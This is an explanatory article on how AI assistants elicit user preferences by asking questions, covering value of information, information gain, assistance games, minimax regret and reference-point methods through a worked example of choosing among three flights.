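# How AI assistants learn users' goals by asking, and when users can ignore the questions

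## Why would an assistant need to ask what its user wants?

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking them questions. Doctors and decision analysts used it in interviews long before AI assistants existed. It matters for assistants because they book travel, write code, and produce long research reports from short written requests, which seldom contain everything the work depends on. Someone who types "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" hasn't said how much extra they would pay to arrive sooner, so two people who type the same sentence may want different tickets.

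Researchers call a request like this underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In its example, a developer builds a trip adviser on a language model. The developer's instructions cover tone, budget and interests, but not whether to warn about the weather or mention visas, and a traveller who gets no visa reminder may be refused entry to the country.

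People leave things out partly because they expect common sense to fill the gap, and partly because they have not yet worked out what they need. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a cited report. They compared the first and last wordings of each question that a researcher reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the last wording contained information missing from the first. Scope (a period, a place, a population) was missing in 45% of the 176, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Because the study covers only three people and the questions they reworded, it is evidence about what users omit rather than how often they omit it.

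Wen and colleagues then stripped the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and ran three agents on both versions. Reports written from the stripped questions answered the original questions less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A user can therefore receive a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question and not notice. Removing stated preferences did less damage than removing scope or terminology, and often the damage was not statistically significant, so an assistant doesn't always need to ask about a missing preference.

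### Guess, ask, or act and accept correction

When a request leaves something out, an assistant can guess, and the guess is often right. Yang and colleagues wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and checked whether models met the ones that the prompt did not mention. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in some circumstances (22.9%), such as the weather warning. Those models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and the stronger ones guessed more, so current models presumably do better. But these are guesses about what most users want, and an assistant can't work out from general competence how much this traveller would pay this Friday to save an hour.

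Many agents guess without showing that they are guessing. Wen and colleagues sorted runs into those where the agent asked the user, those where it stated an assumption and went ahead, and those where it showed no awareness of missing information. The third kind was the most common for every agent. In three of four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs where the agent showed no awareness, possibly because agents notice missing information mainly when the gap is serious.

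Training may explain some of this. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that human raters prefer. If raters judge one reply at a time, they tend to prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question. Developers can also train models to counter this tendency. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training scenarios that put the company's model Claude in ambiguous situations and reward it for pausing instead of assuming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones.

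Answering questions takes the user's time, and badly chosen questions don't help the assistant. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played 44 users, each of whom rephrased a fixed task in their own words for an agent working in a web browser. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. When Li and colleagues forced one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask something before it acted, its completion of the rephrased tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Most failures had a cause other than missing information. Among the runs that did worse than with the original wording, 17.1% lost points only over things the user never mentioned, while in 59.9% the agent acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. The users were simulated, but the results suggest that asking more questions doesn't necessarily make an assistant more useful.

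The remaining option is to act and let the user correct the result. The Minecraft building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues does this. In one episode it builds the walls of a house too high, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra height. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) finds that when users can easily correct an answer, asking first often gains nothing over answering and waiting for the correction. This depends on the action being reversible. Little is lost if an assistant puts the wrong flight on hold, but a correction comes too late if it has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

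### Three flights and one unknown number

Suppose three flights would get the traveller to Lisbon. Flight A costs $300 and takes 14 hours, B costs $450 and takes 10, and C costs $700 and takes 7. The traveller has two objectives, a low price and a short journey, and no flight is best on both. To choose between them the assistant needs a weight, the rate at which this person exchanges one objective for the other. Call it v, the number of dollars an hour is worth to them. The total cost of a flight to the user is then

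total cost = price + v × hours.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user prefers. Here the utility is the negative of the total cost, so the best flight is the one with the lowest total cost. The assistant knows the prices and the hours, but it knows only that v is 20, 60 or 100, and it gives each value a probability of one third. These probabilities are its belief about the user. A belief held before the user has answered any questions is called a prior.

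| Flight | Total cost if v = 20 | Total cost if v = 60 | Total cost if v = 100 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($300, 14 hours) | **580** | 1,140 | 1,700 | 1,140 |
| B ($450, 10 hours) | 650 | **1,050** | 1,450 | **1,050** |
| C ($700, 7 hours) | 840 | 1,120 | **1,400** | 1,120 |

Flight A is best for the user who values an hour at $20, B for the user who values it at $60, and C for the user who values it at $100. If the assistant has to choose without asking, it should take B, whose average cost over the three possible users is 1,050. B is then the default action, which the assistant takes if it gets no answer. But B costs the $20 user 70 more than A would, and the $100 user 50 more than C would. Whether a question is worth asking to avoid those losses depends on its value of information, which is how much asking it is expected to improve the final choice.

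The assistant only needs to know which of three ranges v falls in. A is best when v is below $37.50, C is best when it is above about $83.33, and B is best in between. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) makes the general point that a system can usually reach the best decision without fully knowing a user's preferences, and can leave a preference unlearned when the effort of learning it outweighs the improvement in the decision.

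To learn from an answer, the assistant also needs a response model: an assumption about how likely a user with given goals is to give each answer, or none. Say it asks, "Are you in a hurry?", and assumes that a user with v = 100 says yes 90% of the time, a user with v = 60 says yes 30% of the time, and a user with v = 20 never does. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the answer and rescales the results to add up to one:

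P(v | yes) ∝ P(v) × P(yes | v).

After a yes, the assistant's updated belief, called the posterior, gives a probability of three quarters to v = 100, one quarter to v = 60 and zero to v = 20. The average v rises from 60 to 90. The expected cost is now 1,350 for B and 1,330 for C, so the assistant should switch to C. With a different response model, the same answer would have changed the belief differently. If everyone says yes out of politeness, whether or not they are in a hurry, the answer carries no information and B stays the best choice.

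### The assistance game

So far the user has only supplied answers, but an assistance game treats the user as a second decision-maker. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human observes, though both players know its prior distribution. In the flight example, θ is v. The robot has a reason to ask, watch or wait whenever doing so raises the reward the two expect to share, although no rule requires it to ask questions. The human also has a reason to teach the robot.

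In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. In the first round, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. In the second, the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A human with θ = 0.52 likes paperclips very slightly more. Acting alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips, and considers every θ above 0.5 equally likely, will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each and the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second, so behaviour that looks slightly wrong in isolation can be the best way to inform a partner.

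To infer a human's goal correctly from their action, an assistant needs an accurate model of how the human chooses what to do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's belief after seeing an action depends on both that action and the human's entire policy, which includes what they would have done under every other goal. The response model in the flight example is a small version of such a policy.

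For years, most experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant that helps build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In simulation, a model of a human player needed about 158 building actions with the assistant and 200 without it, and finished more of the house with its help. In a separate study, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed.

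The assumption that the human knows θ fits assistants least well. A Minecraft player looking at the plan of a house knows it, but a traveller may never have put a dollar value on an hour of their time, and the researchers whom Wen and colleagues followed were still working out what they wanted to ask.

### From decision analysis to conversation

Decision analysis began with that difficulty, in choices where objectives conflict and there is no obvious exchange rate between them. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) was the manuscript of a book published the following year. The central figure of a later edition, *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993), is a confused decision maker who probes their own feelings step by step until they can make the trade-offs the choice requires, so the questioning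 helps them as well as the adviser.

Around 2000, AI researchers wrote algorithms to conduct the interview. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) considers prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends on how a woman weighs that risk against having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinics commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35. A full interview was impractical because the problem had more than 70 relevant outcomes, and people tire, need training and still give inconsistent answers. The paper's program starts with a prior distribution over the patient's utility function, which a clinic could estimate from earlier patients. It asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution, and stops once the expected loss from its current recommendation is small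 enough. Boutilier extended this method to plan several questions ahead.

A 2014 model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment. The assistance game of 2016 built on that model and made the user a player. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the game's structure, but their θ is a sentence describing what the user might mean. A language model proposes several such sentences and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. This gives the assistant a rough belief about the user's intent when nobody could list every possible intent in advance.

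### Preferences, facts and permission

Not all of an assistant's questions are about preferences. *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a summary of Anthropic's usage study by the software vendor Darwin AI, reports that 35% of the coding agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. In the flight example, "What is an hour of your time worth?" is a question about preferences, while "Does B include a checked bag?" is a question of fact that the assistant should look up. Anthropic makes the same distinction between gaps that an agent can fill by research and matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The distinction isn't perfect, because the user also has to supply some facts, such as a passport number.

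"May I charge $450 to your card?" is a request for permission. The assistant could be certain that v is 60 and that B is the right flight and still have no authority to buy it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, therefore advises users to state which data an agent may open and which changes need approval, rather than leave the agent to infer these limits from the goal.

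A case from Li and colleagues shows that an agent can satisfy its user and still fail an automatic check. An older user, played by a language model, wanted to hire a freelancer and asked for a fixed price to be confirmed before anything went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The checker recorded a failure because the original task said to send it, but the user gave the agent five out of five.

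The distinction matters most when the traveller doesn't reply. The assistant can reasonably keep recommending B if the traveller ignores the question about the value of an hour, but it should not buy the ticket if they ignore the request to pay.

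## How can the value of a question be measured?

If the assistant asks nothing, it recommends flight B, at an expected cost of $1,050. A question improves on that only if at least one possible answer would make the assistant recommend a different flight. Four steps give its value of information, and a fifth takes off the cost of asking:

1. Find the best action under the current belief, and its expected utility.
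2. For each possible answer, update the belief with Bayes' rule and find the best action under the new belief.
3. Average the expected utilities from step 2, weighting each by the probability of the answer that leads to it.
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from this average. The difference is the value of information.
5. Subtract the cost of asking. If anything is left, the question is worth asking.

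In symbols, let V(P) be the expected utility of the best action under belief P, let P_r be the belief after answer r, and let c(q) be the cost of asking question q. Then

value of information(q) = Σ_r P(r | q) V(P_r) − V(P)

net value(q) = value of information(q) − c(q).

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use the first formula to choose questions for recommender systems.

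Suppose the traveller could tell the assistant the exact value of v. Each of the three possible travellers would then get their best flight, at a total cost of $580, $1,050 or $1,400. These costs average $1,010, so perfect knowledge of v is worth $40, and no question about v can be worth more than that for this choice. The $40 saving needn't all come off the fare, because total cost also includes the traveller's hours.

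Suppose the assistant asks "A or B?" and the traveller answers without error. The $20 traveller says A, and the other two say B. If the answer is A, the assistant knows that v is 20 and recommends flight A, at a cost of $580. If the answer is B, v is equally likely to be 60 or 100, and flight B, at $1,250, is slightly better than C, at $1,260. The average cost is (580 + 2 × 1,250) / 3, or $1,026.67, so the question is worth $23.33.

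The question "B or C?" separates the travellers differently. Only the $100 traveller says C, and gets C at $1,400. The other two say B, which is the best flight for that pair, at $850. The average across the three travellers is $1,033.33, so the question is worth $16.67.

The formula also works when answers are unreliable. Under the response model used earlier, the user answers yes to "Are you in a hurry?" 40% of the time. A yes makes the assistant switch from B to C, which saves $20 on average, and a no changes nothing. The question is therefore worth 40% of $20, or $8.

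The average v is 60, so a minute of the average traveller's time is worth $1. If reading and answering took one minute, all three questions would be worth asking. If the interruption cost the traveller $20, "A or B?" would still have a net value of $3.33, but "B or C?" would have a net loss of $3.33.

The value of a question also changes as answers come in. At the start, "B or C?" is worth $16.67. If the traveller then answers "B" to "A or B?", it is worth $25, and if they answer "A", it is worth nothing. An assistant can therefore recalculate after each answer and stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) describes this stopping rule, and the recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) makes its recommendation once the value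 of the best question falls below a set threshold.

### Bits and dollars

Many systems measure a question by its information gain instead, which is the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goals. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(P) = −Σ_v P(v) log₂ P(v),

in bits. Three equally likely values of v have an entropy of 1.585 bits. After "A or B?", there is a one-third chance that no uncertainty remains and a two-thirds chance that two equally likely values remain, which is one bit. The expected remainder is 0.667 bits, so the information gain is 0.918 bits.

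"B or C?" also yields 0.918 bits, because it singles out one of the three travellers, though a different one from the other question. Identifying the $20 traveller saves a third of the $70 they would lose with B, and identifying the $100 traveller saves a third of $50. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so neither the prices nor the hours affect it.

The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. If travellers answered "A or B?" wrongly 4% of the time, its information gain would fall to 0.689 bits, less than that of an error-free "B or C?", but it would still be worth more, at $17.87. If an assistant already knew that v was either 100 or 140, with equal probability, it could gain a full bit by asking which, but the answer would be worth nothing because C is the best flight either way.

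One remedy is to measure only information about the decision, rather than about everything the assistant doesn't know. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) does this, but notes that the amount of this information does not always correspond to the loss it prevents. Settling an unlikely tie between two good options, for example, can yield many bits and almost no benefit. In the flight example, the two questions still tie under this measure, because each value of v has its own best flight and learning about the best flight is therefore the same as learning about v.

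In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003) tested ways to choose which film a recommender should ask a user to rate next, using ratings of 1,003 films by 5,831 people. They measured how much lower the user rated the recommended film than the best film available. Questions with the highest value of information closed this gap significantly faster than random ones, especially when the system knew little about the user. Asking about the films whose ratings had the highest entropy did about as well as asking at random. This rule is cruder than information gain, because people may disagree about a film for reasons that reveal little about their taste in other films. But the result shows that a question with an uncertain answer may do little to improve a recommendation.

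Information gain makes more sense when the assistant will use the answer many times. Someone who books ten trips a year with similar choices could save up to $400 from an assistant that knows v, if v stays the same. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows more generally that adding a separate decision that depends on the same unknown never lowers the value of information about it. And the flights on the next trip might make "B or C?" the more useful question. An assistant that can't list its future decisions can't do step 2, so a general reduction in uncertainty is a reasonable substitute. It still needs a defined unknown, such as v, to be uncertain about. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that an open-ended interview may have neither a decision in view nor a defined unknown, only many things that might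 be worth finding out.

Bits and value can coincide, as they do for a gambler who bets repeatedly, each time dividing all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to how probable each one is. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves that a signal about the outcome raises the growth rate of the gambler's money by exactly its information gain. A signal with an information gain of 0.918 bits would multiply the money by an extra factor of 1.89 per round, on a geometric average. Every change in the probabilities changes the gambler's best bet, whereas the flight assistant has only three actions, so many changes in its beliefs don't change which action is best.

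### Volume, precision and regret

Volume removal is a simpler criterion, popular in robotics. It favours the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible goals. If P(r) is the probability that the assistant gives to answer r, the expected share removed is

1 − Σ_r P(r)².

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a serious fault in this score. A question with two identical options gets the highest score possible for a two-option question. Someone asked to choose between flight B and flight B has to pick at random, so each answer has a probability of one half and the question scores 0.5. "A or B?" scores only 0.444. Systems that use volume removal work in practice because their search usually stops at another question before it finds one with identical options.

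Near-identical options cause the same trouble. If a robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, volume removal makes it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the range if the user could tell the two apart. Information gain avoids this, because one can also write it as

information gain = H(answer) − E_v[H(answer | v)].

Information gain measures a question's value as the assistant's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty users themselves would have in choosing it. A question with two identical options, "B or B?", has one bit of each and scores zero. In the 2020 paper *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, people answered 15 questions chosen by each method tested, and the robots learned significantly faster from those chosen by information gain.

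Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a cost from the information gain and stop asking when every question scores below zero. They prove that this is the best time to stop for a robot that maximises information gain. But the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, whereas value of information is already in the same units as the cost.

Statisticians who design experiments use Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation determines an unknown quantity near the current estimate. The slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give it for a comparison between two options as

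p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where p is the probability that the user picks the first option and x is the difference between the two options' features. With v as the only unknown, this becomes p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in hours, up to a constant. At an estimate of v = 60, the formula picks "A or C?". Those flights differ by seven hours but by only $20 in total cost, so the user is almost indifferent. With several unknown weights, Fisher information is a matrix, and the designer has to choose what to aim for. D-optimal designs shrink the total volume of uncertainty, A-optimal designs reduce the average variance of the estimates, and E-optimal designs improve the estimate in the direction where it is worst.

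All three designs assume that the choice model is right and the current estimate is roughly right. Their p(1 − p) term is largest when the user is torn between the options, which is when people find a comparison hardest. None of the designs depends on the decision the assistant has to make.

Every measure so far except Fisher information needs a prior. Minimax regret needs only the range of goals a user might have. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define it in stages. The pairwise regret of choosing x over x′ is the most that a user with any of the possible goals could lose by it. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any alternative. The assistant then recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret:

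min_x max_x′ max_u [u(x′) − u(x)].

If v, the dollar value a traveller places on an hour, can be anywhere from 20 to 100, then compared with their best option they could lose up to $300 with A, $70 with B and $260 with C. The assistant recommends B because it limits the loss to $70. Asking "A or B?" lowers this limit to $50 whatever the answer. Asking "B or C?" may leave it at $70, because a traveller who answers "B" could still value an hour at $20.

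| Question | Value of information | Information gain | Volume removed | Largest possible regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | $23.33 | 0.918 bits | 0.444 | $50 |
| "B or C?" | $16.67 | 0.918 bits | 0.444 | $70 |
| "Are you in a hurry?" | $8 | 0.521 bits | 0.48 | $70 |
| "B or B?" | $0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | $70 |

Volume removal comes close to reversing the order that the traveller would want.

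The 2006 paper defends minimax regret mostly on practical grounds. A believable prior over the preferences of many different users is hard to build, while upper and lower bounds are easier to get and maintain. Some clients who used automated elicitation in procurement also wanted a guarantee that they weren't missing savings, which a good average didn't provide. Critics object that the criterion is too cautious, and that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others it recommends. A Bayesian would say the assistant might as well write down its best guess at the probabilities.

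The paper's experiments also bear on the difference between reducing uncertainty and improving decisions. One strategy asked about whichever part of the utility function had the widest remaining range, which reduces uncertainty evenly across the function. Another asked only about the parts that mattered to the current recommendation. The first had better theoretical guarantees, but the second worked much better in practice.

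### Can a free answer do harm?

The value of information is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that Hosiasson also anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

The argument is short. Whatever the traveller answers, the assistant can still recommend B, so the best flight after each answer is at least as good as B under the updated belief. Averaged over the answers, the expected cost of B is still $1,050, because the updated beliefs average out to the prior. The average cost of the best flights therefore can't be higher than $1,050. In symbols,

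Σ_r max_a Σ_v P(v, r) u(a, v) ≥ max_a Σ_r Σ_v P(v, r) u(a, v).

The assistant picks an action a for each answer on the left side, and a single action for all answers on the right. The left side is strictly larger if some answer would make a different action better than that single one.

The result holds on average, so a question can still leave a particular user worse off. A traveller with v = 60 answers yes to "Are you in a hurry?" 30% of the time. When that happens, the traveller gets C, and the total cost is $70 higher than if the assistant had not asked.

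The theorem also relies on the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose every traveller says yes out of politeness, but the assistant still believes its original response model. It then switches to C every time, which raises its users' average cost by $70, from $1,050 to $1,120, even though the question was free and the assistant followed Bayes' rule. For a real assistant, this is probably the theorem's most important limit, because nobody knows the true response model exactly.

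*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the formal conditions for the guarantee. The agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The agent must expect to follow through on its plans after learning, and it needs a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities sum to 1. The guarantee can also fail when other people react to what the agent learns. If an airline could see that a traveller had told their assistant an hour is worth $100, it might raise the price of C. The question must also not change v, which is doubtful if users form their preferences while answering (see "Does asking change what users want or how they judge the result?").

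*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for vague beliefs under several plausible rules for acting on them. An assistant has a vague belief if, for example, it can say only that the probability of v = 20 lies between 0.2 and 0.5. But Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to agents who are not sure what they have observed, such as an assistant that can't tell whether "fine, whatever" means yes.

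Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives a stranger exception. You glance at an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, your evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. If it points at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd. Suppose a bet on odd or on even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you would rightly decline both bets. After looking, you would always buy the losing one, so it is better not to look. This happens because the possible observations overlap, and you can't tell exactly which one you have made. Some philosophers dispute that evidence can work this way. The exception shouldn't matter when a user chooses between two buttons, since the assistant knows which one the user pressed.

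Good's theorem assumes that the agent's values are settled, but many travellers are still working out what they want. London and Mohseni prove a companion result for people in that position. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange and expect to fight over it or split it. On reflection, they notice that it can be split in different ways, and that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni show that pausing to draw such distinctions has strictly positive expected value, provided that people don't already expect reflection to raise or lower their valuation of an option. An assistant therefore has a second reason to ask a question, because the traveller may learn something from it too.

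### Questions that are useful only together

The formula assumes that the assistant acts straight after the answer. This assumption, called one-step lookahead or myopic value of information, can make it miss useful questions. Suppose the assistant already knows that v is 60, so B is the best of the three flights. A fourth flight, D, is the same as B except that it is $60 cheaper, leaves at 5 a.m. and allows only a small bag. If the traveller minds neither the early departure nor the bag limit, D saves them $60. If they mind either, D is $100 worse for them than B. The assistant gives the early departure and the bag limit independent 50% chances of being acceptable.

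D has a one-in-four chance of being acceptable, so the assistant starts by recommending B. If it asks about the early start and the traveller doesn't mind, the chance that D suits them rises to one half. Choosing D would then carry an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $100, so B is still the better choice. If the traveller does mind, the case for B is even stronger. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the question is worth nothing on its own. The same is true of the question about the bag. But with both answers, the assistant can identify the quarter of travellers who should take D and save each of them $60, so the two questions together are worth an average of $15 per traveller.

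If each question costs the traveller $2, an assistant that looks one step ahead asks neither question. One that looks two steps ahead asks about the early start, then asks about the bag only if the first answer is favourable. It expects to spend $3 on questions to gain $15.

Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin point out this failure and suggest looking several steps ahead, or planning the whole conversation as one sequential decision, as Boutilier's earlier work did. Both approaches need far more computation because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every question.

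Choosing questions one at a time is safer when the assistant maximises information gain about the user's goals. Each of the two questions above yields a full bit about the traveller, so such an assistant would ask both. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that choosing the most informative question each time gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence, if the assistant may ask about three times as many questions. Their proof relies on later answers adding less information as knowledge builds up. Tripling the number of questions may be too much for a traveller in a hurry, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether the information will improve the choice of flight.

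### Too many questions to score

Three flights give only three pairs to ask about, but a million products give about 500 billion. To score a pair, a system has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer, which may mean checking every product again. Vendrov and colleagues represent the system's belief about the user as a sample of possible utility functions. With a sample of 1,000, scoring every pair to choose one question would take on the order of 10²¹ operations.

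Shortcuts for finding a good question can miss the best one. Vendrov and colleagues describe one that starts with any pair of options, works out what the system would recommend after each answer, and makes those recommendations the next pair. If users answer without error, this never lowers the value of the question. Starting from "A or C?", it moves to "A or B?", because a traveller who picks C over A should probably get B. But if it starts from "B or C?", the recommendations are B and C again, so it stops at a question worth $16.67, although another is worth $23.33.

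Vendrov and colleagues' method lets prices, hours and other features vary continuously, so a question can include products that don't exist. It improves the question in small steps, then replaces the imaginary products with the nearest real ones. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) similarly constructs comparisons directly, to maximise information gain. Another approach builds the list of options by repeatedly adding the one that helps most. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), if users choose without error, the expected utility of their favourite option on such a list is at least 63% of what the best list could achieve. Assistants built on language models can ask any question that fits into a sentence, which is too many to score, so they have to estimate these quantities for a few candidates.

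## What does an assistant learn when a user names a reference point?

An assistant can also ask the traveller for targets: "Roughly what would you like to pay, and how long would you like to travel?" Suppose the traveller says "about $400 and 9 hours". This answer is a reference point, which gives a desired or acceptable level for each objective. The traveller can give it in a few seconds without knowing anything about the flights. But none of the three flights meets both targets, so the assistant needs a rule for deciding which comes closest.

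Andrzej Wierzbicki developed such a rule around 1980 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Researchers there built economic and environmental models that could generate endless possible plans. Decision analysts usually asked people for weights or a utility function. In *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, Wierzbicki (1979) saw strong evidence that people tend to think in terms of goals or desired levels instead.

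Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, describes the method as an exchange between a boss and a staff. The boss names a desired level for every objective. The staff works out what is possible and proposes a plan, which the boss either accepts or answers with new levels. In the computer version, the user is the boss and the program is the staff. The user sees the best and worst values of each objective, then names levels. The program returns the plan that fits those levels best, plus one alternative for each objective, which it finds by making that objective's level more demanding. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, describe an early version that produces a sequence of such plans without necessarily seeking the optimum of any utility function.

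The staff may propose only non-dominated plans. An option is non-dominated if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Flights A, B and C all qualify, but a $500 flight that takes 11 hours would not, because B is cheaper and shorter.

### Which flight comes closest?

An achievement scalarizing function turns the user's targets into a single score for each option. In its simplest form, it measures how far the option falls short of each target, divides each shortfall by that objective's range across the non-dominated options, and uses the largest result as the score. The flights cost between $300 and $700, a range of $400, and take between 7 and 14 hours, a range of 7 hours.

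| Flight | Price shortfall ÷ $400 | Time shortfall ÷ 7 hours | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($300, 14 hours) | −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B ($450, 10 hours) | 0.13 | 0.14 | **0.14** |
| C ($700, 7 hours) | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

B has the lowest score, so the assistant recommends it. A negative shortfall means the flight is better than the target, so a flight whose largest shortfall is negative beats both targets. A flight misses at least one target if its largest shortfall is positive.

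The full function adds a small term. If d_i is the scaled shortfall on objective i and ε is a small positive number, then

score = max_i d_i + ε Σ_i d_i.

Wierzbicki reverses the signs and maximizes, which gives the same choice. The sum breaks ties. A flight for $455 that takes 10 hours has the same largest shortfall as B, one hour, but its score is slightly worse because it costs $5 more. The sum also discourages lopsided options. With ε = 0.1, the program never selects an option if switching to another would gain, after scaling, more than 11 times as much on one objective as it would lose on the other.

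Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, contrasts this with goal programming, an older method that picks the option at the smallest distance from the targets. Suppose the traveller asks for $500 and 11 hours, and a flight matches that exactly. Goal programming returns that flight because its distance from the targets is zero. The achievement function returns B, which is $50 cheaper and an hour shorter. The economist Herbert Simon had observed that people often stop looking once an option meets their aspiration levels, which he called satisficing. Wierzbicki accepts this as a description of people but sees no reason for a program to do the same.

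A reference point can also select options that no weight can select. Suppose a non-dominated flight costs $600 and lasts 9 hours. It beats B on total cost only if an hour is worth more than $150, and it beats C only if an hour is worth less than $50, so no value of v makes it the best flight. A traveller who asks for $600 and 9 hours still gets it. That is useful if the traveller has reasons that a fixed hourly value leaves out, such as a $600 travel allowance and a dinner to get to, but the flight is the wrong choice if they value every hour equally.

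### What the targets leave unknown

The assistant has now recommended B without working out v. If the traveller looks at all three flights and chooses B, v must lie between $37.50 and about $83.33 an hour. But if they see only B and accept it, v may lie outside that range. A traveller who values an hour at $20 may think B is good enough without knowing that A would lower their total cost by $70.

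Wierzbicki intended this. In the 1998 paper he argues that the program should follow simple instructions and not try to outguess its user by modelling their utility. An assistant that has a belief about v can still treat the targets as evidence, but it needs a response model for them. The question would be worth the full $40 calculated in the last section only if the targets always led travellers to their best flight.

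The traveller doesn't give an exchange rate between dollars and hours, so the rate comes from the list of flights. Dividing by the ranges treats $400 as equivalent to 7 hours, or about $57 an hour. Without the division, a dollar would count the same as an hour. A would miss by 5 (hours), B by 50 (dollars) and C by 300 (dollars), so the assistant would recommend A.

Even with the division, an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose the airline adds a flight that costs $3,300 and takes 6 hours, which none of our three travellers would want. The price range grows to $3,000 and the time range to 8 hours. C now misses the $400 target by 0.1 of the price range, while B still misses the 9-hour target by 0.125 of the time range, so the recommendation switches to C.

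The method still works when the targets are impossible, but the assistant learns very little from their size. A traveller who asks for a free 2-hour flight gets the same ranking as one who asks for $400 and 9 hours, or one who would settle for $800 and 16 hours. Each step between these points adds $400 and 7 hours, which shifts every flight's score by the same amount. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (Barbati and Greco, 2026) gives the general rule, which it credits to Luque and colleagues, that only the balance between the targets affects the ranking.

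A target that is too modest on one objective does more damage. If the traveller says "$650 and 9 hours", C is only $50 over the price target, so its score of 0.125 beats B's 0.14. By setting a loose price target, the traveller has in effect told the assistant to spend the money on speed. With v = 60, C leaves them $70 worse off than B would.

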